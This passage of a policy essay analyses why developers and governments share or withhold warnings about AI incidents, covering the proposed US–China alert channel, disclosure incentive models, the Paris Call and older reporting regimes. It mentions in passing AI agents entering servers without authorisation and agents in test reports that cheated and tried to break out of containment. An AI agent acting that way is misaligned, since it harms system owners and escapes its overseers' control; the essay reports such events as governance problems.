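Some of the losses are avoidable. A developer can replace each name with a code and keep the key, a technique called pseudonymisation. Investigators could then see that one person held two accounts without learning who that person was. The EU's highest court held in 2025 that coded data isn't always personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling could make coded logs easier for developers to share. But Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that undo such protections, and a long conversation often contains enough detail to identify its author.

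As with trade secrets, different recipients can receive different amounts of detail. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest separate levels of detail for publication, for reproducing an incident and for use in court. The Icelandic hospital's regulator could examine the full log under a duty of confidentiality while the public saw only broad categories.

The conflict between protecting privacy and sharing warnings is hardest to avoid when a kind of failure is new. Pustozerova and colleagues note that rare combinations of details may either identify someone or disappear when the database adds noise or withholds small groups. These techniques are most likely to hide a failure when only one case exists, which is also when a warning is most valuable. The developer can still investigate the case and share the cause. For example, the finding that "the model confuses milligrams with micrograms in scanned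 prescriptions" contains no personal data, and any hospital could test for the problem the same day.

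## Why states warn each other or stay silent

A hospital abroad can test its software for a known fault only if someone tells it about the fault. If the developer doesn't, the developer's government might, but governments have their own reasons for staying silent. They worry more about espionage, attack and trade than about customers and lawsuits.

### What a state gains

Most obviously, a state that is warned of a dangerous fault can protect its hospitals and power stations before anyone is hurt. It may also learn about its own country's technology. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent thought the incident had helped Chinese officials realise how powerful the technology was.

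A state that warns another can benefit too, usually more than a developer that warns its rivals. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network during a test. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and have to decide whether the US government ordered it. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports the experts' view that officials might have only minutes to decide if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network. A prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation, so the United States would have a selfish reason to make it.

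The call works only if the Chinese officials believe it, and a government that had ordered an attack could also claim it was an accident. Suppose that of 100 such intrusions, 30 are attacks and 70 are accidents. Without a channel, officials would put the chance of an attack at 30% each time. The table, which also uses invented figures, shows how a channel would change that estimate if the US government warned China of every accident it learned of in time.

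| Accidents the US government learns of in time | Attacks it falsely reports as accidents | Chance of an attack if a warning arrives | Chance of an attack if no warning arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 of 70 | None | 0% | 81% |
| 28 of 70 | None | 0% | 42% |
| 63 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 19% | 68% |
| 28 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 35% | 26% |

In the first row, warnings are completely reassuring, but silence becomes so alarming that the US government would see seven accidents it received no warning about as probable attacks. In the last row, a warning makes an attack seem slightly more likely than it did without a channel.

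A state can make a warning more believable by including information an attacker would want to keep secret, such as how to find the AI agent and shut it out. Including this information is less convincing if the agent has already copied the data a spy would have wanted.

A state that sends warnings may also gain by receiving some in return. This matters most for faults that nobody would mistake for an attack, because the sender gains little else by reporting them. The United States may have more of these faults to report, since its companies run more of the most capable agents, and it could come to resent an exchange in which China mostly received warnings.

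### What a state risks

A warning can expose a state's weaknesses or its intelligence sources. If a government admits that an AI agent escaped from a national laboratory, foreign spies learn that the laboratory's monitoring failed. If it warns about an incident in another country, it may reveal that it has been spying there, and the other country can then close off the source.

Sharing technical detail is also risky because a description of how an agent entered a server shows others how to enter any similar server that nobody has repaired. Advice on controlling agents could help a rival build better ones. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers non-technical topics safer, such as how to run a safety institute or where to set "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. It cautions that even some of these could speed up AI development, as seatbelts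 and brakes let a driver go faster.

There is also embarrassment, and the possibility that other countries will respond with bans or trade restrictions.

Several of these risks came together in spring 2026, during the US strikes on Iran. US forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship and had aircraft and boarding troops ready. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report behind it. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot, which had combined public and classified information and misidentified the ship's cargo, according to a CNN investigation relayed by the Slovenian outlet 24ur. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary disasters to pay attention to this one.

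This was a very serious near miss, and the US government had strong reasons to hide it from China. Disclosure would have revealed a plan to board a Chinese ship, some of what US intelligence knew about the ship's cargo records, and how unreliable the analysts' tools were. China had an interest in knowing because the same mistake could happen again, but the admission might have alarmed Chinese leaders more than it reassured them.

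### The US–China channel

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Kimmel writes that earlier talks had turned into airings of grievances or broken down over unrelated issues.

On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). The talks did not cover US export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

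Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. The White House then announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reported. Earlier that day, China's commerce ministry had confirmed a first AI dialogue without mentioning a channel, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That omission means little, since the ministry spoke before the leaders met. The Chinese news outlet Caixin later wrote that both countries had agreed to the channel.

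It is unclear how firm the agreement was. On 3 October, Brown reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept. By 10 November, Bessent was saying the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

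The two governments have described the arrangement differently.

| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Topics for November | Incident alerts, testing before release, human control | Risks and benefits of AI, without a detailed list |
| What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November | Humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

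The last row draws on Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which gives both Bessent's and Xinhua's descriptions of the Shenzhen meeting. No written statement after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

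The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether it took place.

As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

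### Choosing a threshold

Outside experts have suggested very different thresholds. VOA interviewed Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, for *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An undated policy brief, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, proposes numerical thresholds. The table applies each suggestion to an intrusion like the one at Australia's Medicare portal.

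| Suggested trigger | Would that intrusion count? |
|---|---|
| Triolo: an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Yes |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital | Probably not |
| Policy brief: death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour | Possibly, if it was a serious breach of critical infrastructure, which is debatable for a statistics portal, or if the losses passed $200,000 |

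Triolo's trigger would catch a dangerous agent early, but it could produce many alerts, judging by the number of organisations OpenAI has had to notify. Chan's trigger would produce few enough alerts for senior officials to take each one seriously, but it would miss agents that entered important systems without doing visible damage.

The policy brief proposes giving governments 48 hours to send a short summary covering the failure, its impact and whether the incident was contained. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. The deadline suits an exchange meant for learning but is far too long if a government thinks it is under attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which could handle urgent cases separately.

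### The record of earlier hotlines

A hotline is useful only if someone answers. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, calls from the US embassy went unanswered for hours after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

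Disputes about other subjects can also disrupt regular meetings. In 1998, China and the United States signed an agreement on military safety at sea and in the air. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the talks under it stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. They have since been more regular. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the two militaries held maritime talks in Shanghai in November 2026 and that a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington the same month.

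Chinese officials may have left these calls unanswered because they lacked the authority to say anything before their leaders had decided on a position. Refusing a call is also a way of showing anger. An AI alert would be less vulnerable to this because it can be useful without a reply. If the message lists the servers an agent has entered and the steps for shutting it out, a technician can act on it while the politicians are still refusing to speak. Staffing the channel with technical specialists as well as diplomats would therefore help.

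Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the mechanism requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. That is true of setting it up, but using it in a crisis requires more, because the recipient has to decide whether to believe the other government when it says an incident was an accident.

### What the governments hear from their own companies

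Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither the American nor the Chinese government currently gets the information it would need from its leading AI companies, so the two governments could have nothing to report through the channel even if both wanted to use it.

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Lee and Hedlin want the White House either to make its existing framework for testing frontier models binding or to work with Congress on legislation like the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

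Voluntary commitments don't ensure that regulators learn of incidents. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, companies promised to identify and fix safety problems, but the accord doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for doing so. In October a task force told companies to report rogue behaviour, but it is not a regulator. The federal centre that tests AI models has limited means of finding incidents itself, because its annual budget is $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

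The Chinese government has more power over its companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, recently required safety tests, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control. But several ministries share responsibility for AI, and some lack technical expertise. Many of the best-qualified people work at private research institutes, which can't demand a company's internal logs. Lee and Hedlin also point out that Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Once a model is released this way, its developer sees much less of what it does.

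China does have a strict reporting duty for cybersecurity. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. Serious incidents include leaks of more than a million people's data and direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). An operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time can receive a reduced penalty or none.

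These rules would give Beijing very early notice of an attack on a Chinese hospital. They are less suited to incidents in which a Chinese AI agent harms someone abroad, because they focus on damage to the operator's own network or data. If a developer's agent entered a foreign server but left the developer's own systems intact, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

Even if Lee and Hedlin are right, the channel could still carry some information. US developers have volunteered information about many incidents, California can pass its mandatory reports to the federal government, and victims can also raise the alarm. But governments lack a reliable supply of information, and as the first table shows, that could be dangerous if the other side assumes they have one. For example, if Chinese officials believed that Washington heard about nearly every accident, they would read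 too much into its silence.

### When reassurance requires too much openness

Even a fully informed government may not want to share enough information for others to believe it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described a similar problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals would both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each needs to check that the other is complying. Inspections that would reassure one side may also show it where the other's forces are and how to destroy them.

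Let a be the least openness that would reassure the rival, and s the most openness a state can allow without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

a ≤ s.

Sometimes any inspection strict enough to reassure a rival would also endanger the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control between the great powers before the Second World War, between the superpowers during the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

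How well the theory applies to AI depends on the incident. When a medical model confuses milligrams with micrograms, even a short description is useful, and it barely helps an attacker. Here *a* is low and *s* is high, so sharing should be easy.

If a US company's test agent broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would want evidence that nobody ordered the attack. The best evidence would be the agent's original instructions and logs, but these would also reveal the agent's abilities and perhaps some unpatched security holes. The United States could still release part of the record, since the bank could use its own logs to confirm some of the account.

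A military cyber agent that went beyond its assigned target would be the hardest case. China would have the strongest grounds for suspicion, so a would be very high. But sharing the agent's instructions and logs would reveal a secret weapon and perhaps its intended target, so s would be very low. A channel is therefore likely to work worst in the incidents that could most easily start a war.

Arms control demands more of a state than sending a warning does. A state that limits its weapons has to keep proving that it isn't hiding any, whereas a single alert is useful even if the sender conceals other incidents. The trade-off becomes much harsher if two states promise to report every serious incident and each wants proof from the other.

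A state that discovers another country breaking international rules may want to expose it, but publishing the evidence could reveal a spy or an intercepted phone line. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, examines a partial solution, in which the state shares the evidence with a few trusted officials at an international organisation that can keep secrets. The officials then act on the evidence without circulating it. Carnegie and Carson found that states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency more intelligence after the agency got better at protecting it.

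A comparable body could help with some AI incidents. Suppose US intelligence secretly enters a Chinese developer's network and discovers that one of the developer's AI agents is inside the networks of several Indian banks. The United States could tell the body, which would advise the banks to look for a particular pattern in their logs. Once the banks had found the agent in their own logs, nobody would need to mention the American source.

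This works because the banks hold independent evidence. If the only proof were in the Chinese developer's files, the body would have to ask India to trust a claim it couldn't examine, and China would have no fair chance to respond. Carnegie and Carson also observe that such arrangements give well-informed states quiet influence, because those states choose which violations to report to the organisation.

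The body would also have done little about the Chinese ship. Carnegie and Carson's theory is about a state that wants to expose someone else, but the United States would have been admitting its own mistake. Protecting American sources would have removed one objection to telling China, but the plan to board the ship would have been just as provocative.

### Punishing the country that reports

Disease control offers the clearest evidence on how other states' reactions affect reporting. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. The WHO can also ask the country to confirm unofficial reports. Other countries may restrict travel or trade, but should go no further than necessary and must explain any measure that significantly disrupts international traffic.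 The WHO can't fine a country that ignores these rules.

South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. The next day the United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries, and many other governments soon imposed similar restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry said the country was in effect being punished for its skill in detecting variants. Dutch health authorities later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant and faced restrictions as a result.

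The governments that imposed the bans didn't know how dangerous the variant was, and even a short delay might have given hospitals time to prepare. Such a reaction can make sense for each government that receives a warning and still discourage states from giving the next one.

Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan modelled this choice in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011). In a simplified version, a country that reports an outbreak loses trade worth T and receives help worth A. If it stays silent, it may still lose trade worth S because its partners suspect an outbreak. It reports when

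T − A ≤ S.

If T is 100, A is 30 and S is 20, the country loses 70 by reporting and 20 by staying silent, so it says nothing. If S rose to 80, the country would lose less by reporting. Restrictions based on suspicion can therefore encourage disclosure, because a country can no longer avoid them by staying silent.

Better testing may not help, because a more accurate test makes a report more convincing, and trading partners may then react more strongly. If their reaction raises T to 130, reporting costs 100. A government can't silence unofficial sources, such as journalists and doctors, simply by choosing not to test.

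Data on meningitis support the idea that countries report outbreaks less when they expect restrictions and more when they expect help. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani studied reports to the WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Fewer countries reported cases after Saudi Arabia tightened its vaccination requirements for pilgrims in 1988. After 1996, when an international scheme began supplying vaccines to countries with outbreaks, more of the countries that had stayed silent began to report.

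For AI, T could include bans on a country's models or tighter limits on its access to chips. Bessent has already called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers use them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Beijing admitted that a Chinese agent had damaged foreign hospitals, US officials could cite this to justify further restrictions. But Chinese developers already face considerable suspicion, which makes S high in the model, so an admission may harm them less than it would harm a country with a spotless reputation.

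The help a reporting country would receive, A, is currently close to zero. Governments could raise it by offering engineers to trace an escaped agent, computing power to search logs, or early access to a fix. They could also promise not to use an alert as the sole reason for new trade restrictions. This would be hard to enforce, because a government that wanted to ban a rival's models could usually find another reason.

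### Laws that stop a warning at the border

A developer's own government sometimes prevents it from warning people abroad. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also prohibit anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

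A Chinese developer whose agent found a security flaw in American hospital software could therefore tell the software company. Until the flaw became public, though, the developer could not give the details to the hospitals using the software, the US government or a foreign AI developer. The rules make it harder for attackers to learn about flaws before they are fixed, but they also let the Chinese state learn about flaws before most potential victims do.

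A company can be penalized even after giving a warning that is permitted. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the US foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

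More recently, the Chinese developer Z.ai published a ledger of flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found, saying that all of them were already public. It later removed the ledger and now says on its website that future findings will appear in state databases, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. In the article's interpretation, this suggests that the government may stop Chinese companies from disclosing information even when they want to. That is plausible, but Z.ai may also have acted out of caution, without an order.

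Homeland Security Newswire notes that Chinese developers' technical papers from 2026 describe agents that cheated and tried to break out of contained tests. But managers and officials decide what goes into those papers, so they might leave out a serious incident.

Two Chinese ministries have proposed a further restriction, which would add 23 AI-related technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), the ministries want to reduce the risk that AI technology escapes control or spreads improperly, while allowing normal international exchanges. Depending on how they define the technologies, a detailed account of the training method that caused an agent to enter a server might count as an export of technology, though a notice that the agent had entered it would be unlikely to.

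Western export controls once raised the same problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added software for breaking into computers to its list in 2013. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a security flaw in its product. In 2017 the members exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both terms cover exchanges with the people or organisations responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair.

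OpenAI's email to Services Australia would clearly fit that exemption. It is less clear whether a developer could use it to explain to foreign rivals why its agents attack servers, because the rivals would be responsible for repairing their own models but not the attacked servers. The exemption applies only to controls on intrusion software, so it would not override an order restricting foreigners' access to an AI model, such as the order the US government sent Anthropic in June 2026. China is not a member of Wassenaar, so it has no obligation to follow its rules.

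The two governments could add matching exemptions to their laws for alerts sent through the new channel. The exemptions would need to cover a description of the agent's behaviour as well as the vulnerability it exploited, and to let companies speak to each other's technical staff. Otherwise, an official with an urgent warning might have to ask a licensing office for permission to send it.

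## Signing an agreement and keeping it

Governments and developers may still withhold warnings after the legal obstacles to sharing them are removed. Their reasons for signing an incident-sharing agreement can differ from their reasons for breaking it. Signing brings goodwill and influence immediately, while the duty to report becomes a burden only after something has gone wrong, perhaps years later and under different leaders.

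### Signing without reporting

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to join an agreement whose members promise to report their incidents. Four numbers matter:

- B is what it gains by signing, such as goodwill and a say in later rules.
- C is what it loses by reporting its own incidents.
- p is the chance that an incident it conceals comes to light.
- S is the extra penalty it then suffers for having broken its promise.

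A developer that stays out gets 0. One that signs and reports gets B − C, and one that signs and stays silent gets B − pS on average. It will therefore sign and report only if

B ≥ C and pS ≥ C.

The first condition makes honest membership better than staying out, and the second makes it better than dishonest membership. In the table, which uses invented figures, C is 8 and S is 20.

| Gain from signing (B) | Chance of exposure (p) | Sign and report | Sign and stay silent | Best choice |
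|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | −3 | 2 | Sign and stay silent |
| 5 | 50% | −3 | −5 | Stay out |
| 10 | 15% | 2 | 7 | Sign and stay silent |
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 0 | Sign and report |

Raising the reward for signing doesn't produce any reports while exposure is unlikely. If the reward is small, making exposure more likely doesn't produce reports either, because the developer leaves the agreement. An agreement gets both members and reports only if it raises the reward and the chance of exposure together, or gives some of its rewards only to members that report.

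### Two explanations for compliance

Countries keep most of their treaties most of the time, and scholars disagree about why. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate for months, agree only to terms they find acceptable, and then follow the rules routinely. A government that breaks a treaty usually does so because the wording is unclear, or because it lacks the money or expertise to comply or needs more time. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions seldom helped, and recommended clearer rules, technical assistance and open discussion of each member's compliance record.

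George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high and punishment rare, but drew a different conclusion:

1. Governments choose which treaties to sign and help to write the terms.
2. The more a treaty demands, the more a member can gain by cheating.
3. Governments that can't punish cheating therefore write treaties that demand little.

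High compliance with a treaty may show only that members promised to do what they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what its members would have done without it. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the treaty.

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein re-examined the question in 2005 and concluded that the promise itself had changed behaviour less than it seemed, because much of the difference came from the kind of country that signs.

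The two theories make different predictions about an agreement to share AI incidents.

| Question | Chayes and Chayes | Downs, Rocke and Barsoom |
|---|---|---|
| Why would a member fail to report? | It didn't find the incident, or didn't think the rule covered it | Reporting cost more than silence |
| Which incidents would members report? | Those they have found and the rules clearly cover | Those that cost little to admit, such as attacks by outsiders |
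| What would increase reporting? | Definitions, monitoring tools and staff to receive reports | Penalties for silence, or rewards that depend on reporting |

The Medicare case fits both Chayes and Chayes's explanation and that of Downs and his co-authors. OpenAI couldn't have reported the intrusion in July because it hadn't found it yet. It had a record of the event from 12 August but waited four more weeks, which could be due to the lack of a rule or to fear of the consequences. Better evidence would come from an agreement with clear definitions and a working inbox for reports. If members reported embarrassing incidents that nobody else had noticed, that would support Chayes and Chayes, whereas reports only of hackers misusing their models would support Downs and his co-authors.

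### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out one company, Sakana AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) names eight governments whose leaders attended. Those eight and France are the nine governments on the Dutch list, so someone may have confused attending with signing.

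Japan attended without signing. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the next day that the government should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The British government's press release, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), describes the prime minister's part in the call but mentions no signature. Three weeks later, ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026) still put the number of governments at six.

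| | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Took part, but apparently did not sign | Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom, the United States | |
| Other notable non-signatories | China | Amazon, Google, Meta |

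Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part for the United States. The United States and China, which together are home to most frontier developers and could most easily compel them to report, are missing from the agreement. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed for themselves, so two of the companies with the most incidents to report have made a promise directly to foreign governments.

The signatories made only modest promises about early warning. They are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the detailed passage they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, and sharing "timely" information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. They also recognise the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadline, does not define "serious" and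 names no recipient for reports. It creates no body to follow up and no penalty for failing to report.

If OpenAI had signed the Call before the Medicare intrusion, it could have argued that the breach of a statistics portal wasn't serious, or that writing to Services Australia four weeks after recording the event was timely given the investigation. Nobody would have had the authority to overrule it. A signatory can hardly break this part of the Call, so a perfect record of compliance would mean very little.

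Other parts are firmer. Developers commit to disclose their models' known risks and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. These could matter more for incident reporting than the early-warning passage, because an engineer who found a concealed intrusion could report it through them. The early-warning passage also covers "precursor signals of serious harm", which include some near misses, and it applies to exchanges between companies as well as with governments.

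Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quoted Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa. He did not object to the Call's contents but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up, and pointed to Tumbler Ridge as a test of the industry's voluntary standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported a similar criticism from the French AI safety group CeSIA. Martin-Bariteau's objection is convincing for incidents that a developer would rather hide, but weaker for those that go unreported because each company classifies incidents differently. The Call could help with these incidents if the signatories agree on a classification.

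The signatories haven't even published identical texts. The French president's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both include verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits it. Canada published first, so its text may be an earlier draft, but a signatory that disliked outside checks could still cite it.

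Canada soon had reason to use the early-warning promise. On 30 November it revealed that intruders, apparently helped by AI tools, had entered its government networks. It later confirmed that they had stolen information and that the affected departments included the defence and foreign ministries. Prime Minister Mark Carney raised the matter with the American, French and British leaders and called for international coordination through the G7, the G20 and smaller coalitions. Two of those three governments had not signed the Call. The Call had also created no alert system, because its signatories had agreed only to explore whether they needed one.

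### The White House Accord

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and, as Lee and Hedlin found, doesn't require companies to notify regulators of safety problems. In December the administration added deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

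These deadlines are more specific than the Paris Call, since it will be clear whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. That makes compliance likely on either theory, but hiring an auditor may change little. Anthropic has already given METR's staff employee-level access, and OpenAI invited outside investigators in after the Hugging Face break-in, so much of the commitment may formalise what they already do. It could require more of a company that has worked less with outsiders.

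The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they will choose them before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The incidents an auditor finds can also stay private. If an auditor discovered that an agent had entered an Australian server, neither December commitment would oblige the company to tell Australia.

Google and Meta accepted the American deadlines but did not sign the Paris Call. One reason may be that their home government can do far more to them than France or Canada can. The American accord is voluntary, but in June the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. A company might keep a promise to such a government even without a written penalty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would count that threat as enforcement, but it gives companies much less reason to keep promises to anyone else.

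### Three older reporting systems

International systems for reporting on nuclear accidents, biological research and drug side effects are decades old. Their main difference from AI incident sharing is who can discover an event when the responsible party doesn't report it.

| System | Who reports | Who else may detect the event | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents, 1986 | Governments | Any country with radiation monitors | More than 120 countries |
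| Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, since 1987 | Governments | Doctors, defectors and intelligence agencies, sometimes | Under half the members each year until the early 2020s, somewhat over half since |
| WHO database of drug side effects, since 1968 | National drug agencies | Patients, doctors and pharmacists | More than 150 countries |

**Nuclear accidents.** After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had discovered the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any countries at risk "forthwith" if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for safety there. The country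 must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The convention has no penalties. It also leaves out accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to report those voluntarily.

Japan sent the IAEA information from the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but within days the agency's director general publicly asked for faster and more detailed reports. Japan could hardly have hidden an accident that was live on television, so Fukushima is a weaker test of whether states follow the convention than a release that nobody saw.

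In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear reactors. The IAEA asked governments what had happened, and none admitted to a release. Olivier Masson and colleagues collected more than 1,300 measurements and traced the material to the southern Urals, where they considered Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, a likely source (*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*, 2019). Russia denied any accident there.

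Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the convention. The concentrations in the rest of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that the release didn't matter for safety abroad. Chayes and Chayes would point to the unclear threshold. But a government that wanted to warn its neighbours could have done so without being obliged to, and Russia stayed silent after scientists had published a map.

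Europe's scientists could find the region because radioactive dust travels and anyone can measure it. An AI agent that enters a server leaves traces in the server's logs and the developer's logs, which other countries can't see. If governments will deny an event that hundreds of instruments have recorded, a promise of early warning is less reliable for events that only the developer has recorded.

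**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing or possessing biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations on topics such as high-security laboratories, vaccine factories, past weapons programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. This commitment is only politically binding, so members face no legal consequences if they don't submit declarations.

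Many of the countries that submit nothing are small, with few laboratories and few officials to fill in the forms. This supports Chayes and Chayes's argument, and helping these countries with the paperwork is a sensible remedy. In the worst failure, which had nothing to do with paperwork, the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme after signing the convention and left it out of its declarations in the late 1980s. In 1979 anthrax had leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the real cause became known only in the 1990s.

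A yearly count of declarations would have counted the Soviet Union as a member that complied. The same could happen with AI if an agreement measured success by the number of reports. The Soviet government owned the laboratories it concealed, whereas most AI developers are private companies. A government may therefore file an incomplete report in good faith because a company has told it nothing. A company's engineers can change jobs and talk to journalists much more easily than Soviet scientists could. That makes a large secret harder to keep, though only a few people may know about a single intrusion.

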